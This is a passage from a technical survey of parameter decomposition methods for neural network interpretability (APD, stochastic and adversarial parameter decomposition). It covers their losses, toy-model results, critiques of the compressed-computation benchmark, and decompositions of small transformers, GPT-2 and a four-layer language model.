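The choice of k was part of the cause. An average input has one active feature, so the natural choice is k = 1. But the number of active features varies from batch to batch, and with k = 1 roughly half of all batches have more active features than available components. As a result, APD put two complete functions into some components. Braun and colleagues instead used k = 1.28, which gave almost every batch enough components. Most batches then had more components than they needed, and APD split some functions between several components.

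### Mechanisms that span two layers

Braun and colleagues next divided the 50 neurons between two layers, so that the network could spread a single function over both. Starting with 200 components, APD again found components that matched individual functions, with weights in both layers. But more components combined two functions than in the one-layer network.

Limiting each component to rank one in every layer largely solved this. A rank-one component can't hold two complete functions, and the splitting of functions between several components almost disappeared too. The fix worked because these mechanisms have rank one in each layer. It would not suit mechanisms that need several dimensions, which APD was meant to be able to find.

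In another test, Braun and colleagues built a two-layer network by hand. Its inputs were a number x and four on-off switches, and each switch added a different wavy function of x to the output. Ten neurons, typically spread across both layers, computed each function. APD approximately separated the four functions, but some weights ended up in the wrong component, and small changes to the settings caused large differences in the result. They say they picked the published result from many runs.

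In all of these networks, each mechanism corresponds to one feature of the input. Filan thought this made the experiments more about representations than mechanisms. Sharkey agreed, and explained that networks with several computational steps and a known answer had been harder to train. Sharkey suggested that a better test would place a rotation between the two halves of the toy model of superposition. Every input would use the whole rotation, so APD should find it as one component, separate from the components for individual features.

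### Why APD stayed with toy models

The most serious problem with the experiments is that Braun and colleagues tuned the method using the mechanisms it was meant to find. Sharkey told Filan that they had searched for values of k that produced these known mechanisms. Conjecture had at least looked for signs of good settings that did not depend on the ground truth, but APD had no such signs. The experiments therefore show that APD's losses can lead to the right mechanisms, but not that someone who didn't already know the mechanisms would find them.

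The weights of the three losses mattered even more than k. Braun and colleagues set the weight of the simplicity loss to 0.7 for the model with five features and to 20 for the one with 40. They found larger toy models less sensitive and hoped the trend would continue.

APD also needs too much memory. Each component can be as large as the network, and the number of components may grow with the number of weights. In the worst case, APD would have to store a trillion numbers for a network with a million weights. Braun and colleagues expected low-rank components to reduce the memory needed. Calculating the attributions also takes a separate backward pass through the network for every output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Compute remains a problem for later methods. Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms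 From Neural Networks* still describes decomposing large models as requiring "vast compute".

Gradients are also a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0, and gives the first 99.995% of its attention. A small change in the first token's score has almost no effect, so extrapolating from the gradient, cutting that score from 10 to 0 would shift the attention by only 0.05 percentage points. In fact, the first token's share would fall to 50%. APD could therefore miss a component that the network depends on. Sharkey was keen to replace gradient attributions, and the next method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), did so.

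Braun and colleagues thought some of the misplaced weights in their hand-built network might come from the simplicity loss's bias against mechanisms that span several layers. They suggested that a version of the learning coefficient from singular learning theory might replace rank, but called the idea speculative.

### Does the network really compute in superposition?

Braun and colleagues' doubts about the 50-neuron network turned out to be justified. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), supervised by Heimersheim, traced the network's advantage to an accidental property of its residual stream. The paper first appeared as a post on 23 June 2025, according to LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* page.

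The 100 random directions in the stream are not exactly at right angles. Two of them typically overlap by about 0.03 in either direction. If feature 1 is at strength 1 and overlaps with feature 2 by 0.03, the stream delivers 1 to the first output and 0.03 to the second. The correct outputs are 2 and 0, so the neurons have to add 1 to the first and subtract 0.03 from the second. Their actual task is to produce

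ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

The matrix M contains the corrections for all the overlaps. Each correction is small, but one active feature disturbs 99 other outputs. At full strength, the squared errors add up to about 0.1, compared with 1 for failing to compute the feature's own ReLU.

Bhagat and colleagues trained an equivalent network without the residual stream, which allowed them to change M freely. When M is zero, ignoring half the functions gives an average loss of 0.0833 per feature. If the network computed 100 functions in superposition, its loss should be lower than this even with M at zero, but with sparse inputs it was not. The loss fell as they made M larger, up to a point, and random matrices worked nearly as well as the original one.

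When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately rose back to that of the simple solution. This suggests that M does more than help the network find a good solution during training. The neurons also mostly read from and wrote to a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M. A solution they constructed from M alone beat the 0.0833 figure too, but not the trained network, and they could not fully explain how the network uses M.

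This makes the experiment weak evidence that APD can handle computation in superposition. The trained network did spread its response to each feature over shared neurons, and APD did separate those responses. But the neurons also correct the overlaps in the stream, so it is no longer clear that 100 separate ReLU functions are the right ground truth. Bushnaq and colleagues used the same 50-neuron network to test SPD in June 2025, so the problem affects that test too. It does not affect the results on the toy model of superposition.

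A year later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found a version of the network that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the residual stream and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

To see why the power matters, suppose a network can either compute half the functions perfectly and have an error of 1 on the rest, or have an error of 0.75 on all of them.

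| Solution | Average squared error | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| Half perfect, half ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal errors on all | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Squared error favours ignoring half the functions, and the fourth power favours sharing the neurons. Accordingly, the networks trained with squared error computed 50 functions and dropped the others. The networks trained with higher powers computed all 100 about equally well, for every power that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried from 2.5 to 8. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that squared error leads to sharing in toy models that only store features, so its effect depends on the task.

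The new solution is also easier to understand. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output weights distinguish features by which neurons are active. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output was always for the second feature. Given these sets, they could rebuild the network from three numbers, with a loss 13% higher than the original's. Ignoring half the functions gives a loss about 28 times as high as the original's. They plan to use this network, with its known solution, to test APD and SPD again.

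## When is a component in use? Stochastic parameter decomposition

APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, then kept the top k. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced both steps with a removal test. Under their method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a component is in use on an input to the extent that one can't remove it without changing the output. Goodfire's announcement of the method, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, compares it to Jenga, in which players try to remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

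Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had moved to Goodfire by then. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Sharkey said that Apollo had decided, with the team's agreement, to concentrate on evaluating models' behaviour, and that the move followed from this decision.

### Three meanings of "active"

A sparse autoencoder's latent is active when its value is above zero, whether or not any later layer uses it. An APD attribution measures an effect on the output, but it is based on a gradient, which only describes the effect of small changes. SPD covers the whole range from full strength to complete removal. It gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1, which is the lowest strength to which one can reduce the part without affecting the output. A part is unnecessary on this input if g is 0 and has to stay at full strength if g is 1.

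Two earlier examples show how the three measures differ.

| Case | Latent's value | Gradient attribution | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large direction that no later layer reads | High | 0 | 0 |
| An attention score of 10, against 0 for the other token | High | Almost 0 | About 0.5 |

In the second case, cutting the score to 0 would halve the first token's share of the attention, but cutting it to 5 would lower that share only to 99.3%. If a drop that small doesn't matter, the part that produces the score has a causal importance of about 0.5.

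As in APD, one must be able to remove the unused parts in any combination and by any amount without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) explain why with an example of two parts that cancel out. Suppose A adds 3 to an output and B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both are in use.

The opposite happens when one part backs up another. If B takes over whenever A is missing, we can remove either part without breaking the network, but not both, so at least one must count as in use. A part can therefore be causally important even though the network could work without it.

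### Subcomponents and masks

SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent outputs U_c scaled by how far the activation extends along V_c. Singular value decomposition also produces pieces of this form, but SPD's directions don't have to be at right angles. SPD can also have more subcomponents than the matrix's rank, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents take far less memory than APD's components. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million in the matrix itself.

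Measuring causal importance directly would require testing a huge number of combinations of removed subcomponents. SPD instead trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict its causal importance. The network's only input is the activation's dot product with V_c, and SPD clips its output to between 0 and 1. Sharkey described this network to The Cognitive Revolution as a slightly fancy threshold.

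A training step works like this:

1. Run the original network on an input and record the activation that enters each matrix.
2. Predict g_c for every subcomponent.
3. Draw a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each, and calculate its mask, m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c.
4. Run the network again with the weights W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictors to reduce the losses below.

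The mask always falls between g_c and 1. A subcomponent with g at 1 stays at full strength, and one with g at 0 can end up at any strength at all. The losses are

Faithfulness: (1/N) Σ ‖W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ‖²

Reconstruction: D( f(x, W′), f(x, W) )

Importance: Σ |g_c|ᵖ

N is the number of weights in the network, and D measures the difference between two outputs. A second reconstruction loss masks only one matrix at a time, which makes training less noisy. The importance loss has a small weight β and an exponent p, which can be any positive number. This loss pushes every g towards 0, and the reconstruction losses counteract this wherever removing a component would change the output.

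### One pass with three subcomponents

The three arrows W₁, W₂ and W₃ make a convenient example. When only feature 1 is present, the activation is (1, 0). A matrix with the arrows as its rows turns this into three readings, and a ReLU follows. The matrix has rank two, but it splits exactly into three subcomponents, each of which reads along one arrow and writes to one output. Suppose the predictors are still inaccurate:

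| | Subcomponent 1 | Subcomponent 2 | Subcomponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Predicted g | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random r | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Mask m | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Masked reading | 0.9 | −0.22 | −0.45 |
| Output after ReLU | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Original output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squared error is 0.01, and the importance loss with p = 1 is 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.1. Raising the first g would reduce the error. The second g has no effect on the output, because the ReLU discards negative readings, so the importance loss brings it down to 0. Subcomponents 2 and 3 respond to the activation but are not in use.

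The first g will end up slightly below 1. Averaged over the random draws, the squared error is (1 − g)²/3. With the penalty βg added, the total is lowest at g = 1 − 1.5β. If β is 0.003, the value Bushnaq and colleagues used for their smallest model, g is 0.9955. If β were 0.3, g would be 0.55, and the output would often be wrong.

So the penalty makes causal importances too small, much as the L1 penalty makes latent values too small. But g only sets the lowest strength to which a subcomponent can be reduced, and the subcomponent itself can keep its full size.

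### Why the masks are random

Removing every unused subcomponent completely would test only one combination of removals, and a false decomposition could pass that test. Suppose, for example, that a layer passes two-dimensional activations on unchanged, and that its inputs lie along five directions spaced evenly around a circle. A correct decomposition has two subcomponents, and both are in use on nearly every input.

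A false one could have a separate subcomponent for each of the five directions, so that each input needs only one. Together the five add up to 2.5 times the layer's matrix. To satisfy the faithfulness loss, the decomposition can include filler equal to −1.5 times the matrix, which is never in use. For an input of length 1 along the first direction, the correct output is 1:

| Unused subcomponents | Output along the first direction |
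|---|---|
| All removed | 1 |
| All at full strength | 1 |
| Other four directions present, filler removed | 2.5 |
| Filler present, other four directions removed | −0.5 |

The false decomposition passes when the unused components are all fully on or all fully off, but fails when they are partly on. Sharkey told The Cognitive Revolution that APD allowed this kind of compensation because it could leave a component switched off on every input. SPD repeatedly turns every unused subcomponent partly on, so any that were there only to compensate would disturb the output.

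Random removal had previously been used only to check finished decompositions. According to the SPD paper's acknowledgements, Heimersheim suggested training on an early version of it. This makes the condition part of the method, but random removal can then no longer serve as an independent check. Apollo lost a check in the same way when it trained autoencoders on the output.

Random draws can also miss rare failures. If 20 unused subcomponents cause harm only when all are below half strength, about one draw in a million will reveal the harm. The 2026 successor therefore searches for harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues say nobody had previously applied this test to an SPD decomposition.

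### Splitting no longer pays

The importance loss resembles an autoencoder's sparsity penalty, but splitting affects it differently. An autoencoder can replace a latent with two copies at half the value without changing the reconstruction. If SPD splits a subcomponent that is in use into two halves, the network still needs both at full strength, so each has a causal importance of 1.

| | Penalty for one unit | Penalty for two halves |
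|---|---|---|
| Latent with value 1, p = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent with value 1, p = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Subcomponent with g = 1, any p | 1 | 2 |

Autoencoders therefore need p to be at most 1, while Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 2 in most of their experiments. Even at p = 1, an autoencoder can lower its penalty by giving a combination such as "blue square" its own latent. An SPD subcomponent for "blue square" would have to be part of a sum that equals the original weights, and the network would have to work with that subcomponent partly present on all other inputs.

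### Results on the toy models

The first tests repeated APD's experiments on the toy model of superposition. The researchers then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, between the model's two halves:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

This is the simplest version of the test Sharkey had suggested to Filan, with a rotation of zero degrees. It also tests the claim about splitting, because a dictionary trained on the identity layer could always use more latents.

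| Model | MMCS, APD | MMCS, SPD | Length ratio, APD | Length ratio, SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | Failed | 1.000 | Failed | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | Failed | 1.000 | Failed | 1.031 |

The length ratios are near-perfect, so the shrinkage has almost disappeared. APD's simplicity loss penalised the size of the weights, which worked against the faithfulness loss. SPD needs no simplicity loss because its subcomponents have rank one from the start.

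The MMCS is also stronger evidence here than it was for APD. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, whose columns all lie along one line, so a single subcomponent can't match five columns that point in different directions.

In the small model with the identity matrix, SPD found five subcomponents for W and two for the identity, and shrank the spare ones almost to zero. It matters that SPD used two subcomponents for the identity rather than five, but those two have no individual meaning, since many pairs of rank-one matrices have the same sum.

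### The network with 50 neurons

The results on the 50-neuron network are harder to interpret. SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split the output matrix into 50, but an input with a single feature used many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these 50 form one mechanism of rank 50. They now attribute APD's division of the same matrix into about 100 components, one per feature, to a poor choice of k.

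They were originally unsure which answer was right, so the output matrix did not really provide a test against a known answer. They prefer SPD's version because it reproduces the network's use of its neurons more closely and because its subcomponents, unlike some of APD's, don't partly compute a second function.

Only the input matrix separates by feature, plausibly because it reads from a 1,000-dimensional stream in which the 100 features are almost at right angles, so the subcomponents for absent features respond only weakly. The output matrix reads from only 50 neurons, where 100 directions must overlap, and no ReLU follows to remove the interference.

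The number 100 is not strong evidence in this experiment, because SPD started with only 100 subcomponents per matrix. The deeper networks are a better test. With the 50 neurons divided between two layers, SPD started with 400 subcomponents and found 100 functions spread over both layers. In a network with 51 neurons in three layers, it started with 500 subcomponents and found 102 functions. APD had struggled with more than two layers. But the results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents' contributions were slightly too large, for reasons the researchers did not understand.

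The decomposition still depends on β. In the one-layer network, a low value left several input subcomponents in use for the same feature, while a high value broke the output matrix into roughly one subcomponent per feature, which looks like feature splitting. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team's 2026 post about its next method, points out that this came from a larger penalty rather than a larger dictionary.

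According to the post, a bug was also to blame. The researchers had let g fall slightly below 0 during training to keep the predictors trainable.

### Choosing β without the answer

SPD is easier to tune than APD mainly because it has no k. A small change in the weights could make APD select a different component, which abruptly changed the output. The components APD left out also received no training signal, whereas SPD trains every subcomponent on every input. Goodfire still described SPD's sensitivity to its settings as "non-trivial", and the best β ranged from 0.003 for the smallest model to 0.000005 for the three-layer network.

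Bushnaq and colleagues suggested several signs of a good β that don't require knowing the mechanisms, as Conjecture had done for autoencoders:

- The masked network performs almost as well as the original.
- Its errors are no larger than interference from unused mechanisms could explain.
- At least some subcomponents have a causal importance of 1 on most inputs.
- SPD recovers a mechanism that the researchers already know or have planted.

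The last could work even in a language model. One could insert an identity matrix between two layers, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and check whether SPD identifies it as a single high-rank mechanism.

### What SPD postponed

APD's components could span several layers and have any rank. SPD's subcomponents can't, so researchers have to group them into components afterwards. This was easy in the toy models, since the researchers knew the mechanisms and could see which subcomponents were in use together. In general, grouping requires a clustering method, which they left for later work.

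Like APD's simplicity loss, the importance loss is biased towards mechanisms in a single layer. It penalizes each subcomponent in use, so a mechanism spread over three layers gets at least three times the penalty of one that fits into a single subcomponent.

The Cognitive Revolution's interviewer asked Sharkey how one could know that 50 subcomponents were really one mechanism. Sharkey replied that it depends on how finely one decomposes the network. A sudden rise in reconstruction error, or many causal importances between 0 and 1, suggests the decomposition has gone too far.

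The predictors are also limited because each receives only what its own subcomponent reads, while whether a subcomponent matters may depend on what happens elsewhere in the network. When a predictor has too little information to determine this, it has to err on the side of marking the subcomponent as in use.

### Small transformers

This limitation is more serious in a transformer, where a token's importance depends on the other tokens. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A predictor that sees one token at a time may have to give both occurrences of "bank" the same score, although the second is probably more important for what follows. Smith had earlier worked on sparse autoencoders with Cunningham.

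They added a small attention layer so that the predictors could take other tokens into account. "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" expresses less concern about powerful predictors than Anthropic did about powerful encoders, because the predictors only determine what the masks may remove.

Christensen and Smith first decomposed a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. An attention head gives each token a query, a key and a value. Tokens attend to tokens whose keys match their queries, and receive those tokens' values. In the task, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. This takes two steps:

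1. In the first layer, the token after the special one attends to it and so picks up the information that it comes next.
2. In the second layer, the final special token attends to that token and copies its identity.

SPD found this circuit. Five of the six query, key and value matrices each needed only one of their 100 available subcomponents. The second layer's value matrix used 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of any one of 128 tokens. The decomposed model reproduced the original's output almost exactly, but its first-layer attention pattern differed noticeably. The difference may be harmless, since the answer depends on very few positions in that layer.

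Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, SPD can build a new shortcut that writes "golf" in the last layer, using weights that the two sentences don't otherwise need. To discourage this, they replaced a random subset of layers with their decomposed versions at each step and left the rest of GPT-2 intact, so that a shortcut couldn't depend on the other layers being decomposed too.

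Only 96 subcomponents were in use across both sentences. In the first MLP layer, one was specific to "obe" (part of "Kobe"), one to "Bryant" and one to "Woods". Removing the corresponding directions from GPT-2's original weights made the correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other sentence or on 100 other facts. For Bryant, removing both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions had the largest effect. GPT-2 still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

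Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where GPT-2 stores these facts, earlier in the network than previous work had indicated. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a subcomponent that separates "Woods" from the words of one other sentence might only help identify the name. Removing it could then damage GPT-2's recall of every fact about Woods. Testing other facts about Woods would distinguish the two explanations.

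In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey introduced targeted parameter decomposition, a separate method based on the idea of decomposing a model for selected data. It recovers only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less compute than decomposing the whole model.

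## Does the new unit hold up in a language model? Adversarial parameter decomposition

SPD had worked on toy networks, and Christensen and Smith had applied it to GPT-2 small on just two sentences. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model on the full range of text it had learned from. They used a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because an earlier method was already called APD. They had trained the model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. They decomposed the 28 million parameters in its attention and MLP layers and left out the matrix that converts between tokens and activations.

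### Why random removal is too weak a test

SPD's random masks can miss harmful combinations of removals, and in language models this turned out to be a serious problem.

Suppose a decomposition marks 200 parts as unused, but they form 100 pairs that cancel out. In each pair, one part adds a to an output and the other subtracts a. By SPD's definition, all 200 are in use. With random masks m₁ and m₂ between 0 and 1, a pair leaves an error of a(m₁ − m₂). These errors are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel across pairs, and the typical total is a√(100/6), or about 4a. Masks chosen to maximize the error would keep every part that adds and remove every part that subtracts, for an error of 100a. Random masks will practically never come close to this. SPD's importance loss is also lower when all 200 parts are marked as unused, so training may well settle on this mistake.

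VPD therefore adds a loss with adversarial masks. The masks follow the same formula as in SPD, m = g + (1 − g)r, but an optimizer sets the numbers r. It calculates how the output error depends on each r, then adjusts them all to increase the error, keeping them between 0 and 1. VPD keeps the random masks in a second loss with equal weight, mainly to stop training from stalling early.

An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test. In a network that computes in superposition, unused circuits add a little noise to the output. The adversary could keep all the circuits whose noise is positive on a particular text and remove the rest. In the example, suppose the two parts of each pair swap signs at random from text to text. Masks tailored to one text still produce an error of 100a on that text, but typically only 10a on any other.

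Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to penalise only masks that do harm on many texts. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Training uses a scheme that takes less compute, in which each place in the batch keeps its masks from one step to the next while the text there changes. The adversary adjusts the masks three times per step.

### Leftovers, frequency and grouping

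SPD's subcomponents added up to the original weights only approximately. VPD gives each matrix an extra Δ-component that contains whatever is missing:

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

The sum is now exact by definition. A Δ-component can have any rank, so it could hide a lot of computation. To prevent this, the researchers penalise its size and fix its causal importance at 0. Fixing the importance at 0 lets the adversary remove any amount of the component.

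Another new loss deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. The researchers had noticed some that did one thing when the activation extended forwards along their reading direction and another when it extended backwards. SPD's importance loss gives no reason to separate the two jobs if they never occur together, because one subcomponent is in use either way. The new loss is roughly proportional to

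Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

where s_c is the number of tokens in a batch that use subcomponent c. A subcomponent in use on 1,000 tokens contributes 9,967. Two subcomponents in use on 500 tokens each contribute 8,969 together, so separating the jobs pays. If all 1,000 tokens needed both, separating them would double the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and regard this penalty as a stand-in that worked well enough.

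They also replaced SPD's tiny predictors of causal importance with one large transformer. It receives the activations at all 24 decomposed matrices for every token in the passage, including later ones. A token may matter only because a later token attends to it, so this removes the limitation that had troubled Christensen and Smith. Judging by its listed dimensions, the predictor has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose.

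SPD had left open how to group subcomponents into components that span several matrices. VPD's grouping method minimises a description length much like APD's:

Σ s_i (log₂k + α r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens that use group i, and r_i is the group's total rank. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, usually one of the pairs whose merger would shorten the description most. It stops when further merging would lengthen the description. With 10,000 groups and an α of 8 bits, merging two equally common subcomponents shortens the description if each is used on more than about 55% of the tokens that use the other.

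The method counts only subcomponents in use on the same token, so it can miss a query and a key that work together from different positions. The researchers did not tune α carefully. They rarely needed the groups, because they could usually interpret subcomponents individually.

### How much of the model the pieces reproduce

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training. Each token uses 205 of them on average. For comparison, the ranks of the 24 matrices add up to 18,432.

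The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on its subcomponents, without the Δ-components. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the subcomponents in use | 2.94 | 12% |

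Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in training compute. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues knew of is from Gao and colleagues, whose autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is weak evidence because the models are so different, but VPD replaces every layer.

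The adversarial results are much weaker. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence below 11. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unused subcomponents ruins the model's predictions, although these combinations are hard to find. The researchers think a better adversary would help, but they don't know how much robustness a correct decomposition should have. They suggest it should at least withstand the removals people would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

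### Comparisons with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once. VPD increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders did for the same number of active units. This held both for transcoders that write to one layer and for those that write to several, even when the researchers counted active weights instead of units.

Part of VPD's advantage came from being trained on the output. The advantage disappeared against transcoders that had also been trained on the output, the best of which raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders failed badly on kinds of input they had not been trained on. VPD's figure stayed in the same range whether the MLP layers were replaced one at a time, given the original activations, or given activations with earlier errors. This is what one would expect if VPD's subcomponents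 are parts of the original computation rather than an imitation of it.

The interpretability test gave a language model several passages that use a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and the model had to pick the odd one out. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the output, provided that causal importances below 0.1 counted as zero. Ignoring these small values seems fair, because it raised the decomposed model's loss by only 0.01. But Heap and colleagues found that even random networks can produce readable latents, so such scores can't show that the subcomponents are right.

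The test for feature splitting checks the prediction from the rotation example that extra capacity should go unused. The researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. By the count used in this test, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. In transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

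A second test checked for latents that had split. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large. For VPD, 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest. This is weaker evidence than the constant count, because VPD's subcomponents match poorly between runs anyway.

When the researchers repeated training with only the random seed changed, the best-matching subcomponents across runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for the directions they read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. VPD was slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the output, but far less consistent than ordinary transcoders, which reached 0.81. Whole subcomponents had a similarity of only 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices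 is the product of the similarities of their two directions.

Some disagreement is harmless, since a mechanism of higher rank can be divided into rank-one pieces in many ways. If that explained all the disagreement, grouping the subcomponents should have restored agreement, but it raised the score only to 0.32. Imperfect grouping may partly explain the low score.

This is a poor result by the standard Conjecture set in 2022, when it compared dictionaries with each other. Bushnaq and colleagues question that standard, because networks may learn well precisely because many settings of their weights work, and so there may be a range of equally good decompositions. They still call components with all the required properties strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

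### One behaviour in several heads

Attention layers are where VPD offers most that is new. Splitting the query and key matrices into subcomponents turns a head's attention score into a sum over pairs:

Σ (x · V_q)(U_q · R U_k)(V_k · x′)

The first factor measures how strongly the current activation x triggers the query subcomponent, and the last measures how strongly the earlier activation x′ triggers the key subcomponent. The middle factor measures how well the two subcomponents match in a particular head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, so a pair can match at some distances and not at others.

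Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, one head in the second layer gives the previous token about 60% of its attention, but other heads in the layer also attend to it. VPD attributes this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both in use on over 96% of tokens. In several heads, they match most strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

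The removal test is better evidence than the fact that the subcomponents span several heads. VPD decomposes the matrices of all heads together and penalises each subcomponent in use, so it favours one shared subcomponent over a separate one for each head.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens. That key subcomponent is active on 16% of tokens. The pair matches at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Both behaviours use this query subcomponent, which would be hard to see by studying whole heads.

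### How the model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues used the sentence "The princess lost her crown" to follow a computation through all the layers. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction under random and adversarial masks, and found a set of 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent directly affects later ones.

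The two strongest routes to "her" make sense:

- In the first, MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the word "lost". Removing the attention subcomponent that delivers it changes the model's top prediction to "his".
- In the second, MLP subcomponents in the first and third layers respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

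Without random or adversarial masks, the search returned a much simpler circuit of six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two main routes. The probabilities of "her" show that this circuit leaves something out.

| Circuit | Unused parts removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

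With everything else removed, both circuits predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they don't include the parts that suppress other answers.

A second example, closing the bracket in "< u , v >", shows why the adversarial version is more trustworthy. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention output subcomponents at the last token before the bracket, the probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same subcomponents from their circuit. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the model's 0.015. With the unused parts removed instead, it stayed near 1, which would wrongly suggest that the layer didn't matter.

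In their post about the paper, the researchers say this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding such circuits, because those methods don't use an adversary.

The circuits are not complete explanations either. The researchers traced only the main routes and didn't try to understand all 150 subcomponents. The gradients can also miss large effects, as they could in APD. And a graph of influences shows that one subcomponent affects another, but not what function connects them, so it can't be run as a program.

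The sentence "The prince lost his crown" gave a similar circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of them shared with the first. The six-part version of this circuit predicts "his" when applied to the princess sentence. The researchers suggest that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a step in the model's algorithm, changing it should change that step and little else. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer that the model uses on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. They edited one of the six, replacing the direction it writes to with the direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

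As a baseline, the researchers trained small additions to the same weight matrix to produce the same change. An addition trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens but larger ones on other text. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The researchers had used the subcomponent to find the training examples, so the baseline also depended on the decomposition. They chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, and they call the example cherry-picked, so it shows that such an edit can work but not how often.

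### Decomposing only what a task uses

Vigouroux and Sharkey designed their targeted method for researchers who want to understand only one task. Running an existing method on that task's inputs alone, as Christensen and Smith had done, leaves the weights those inputs don't use free to take any value, so the resulting pieces can have unpredictable effects on other text.

Targeted parameter decomposition avoids this by training on two streams of data and treating the Δ-component differently in each:

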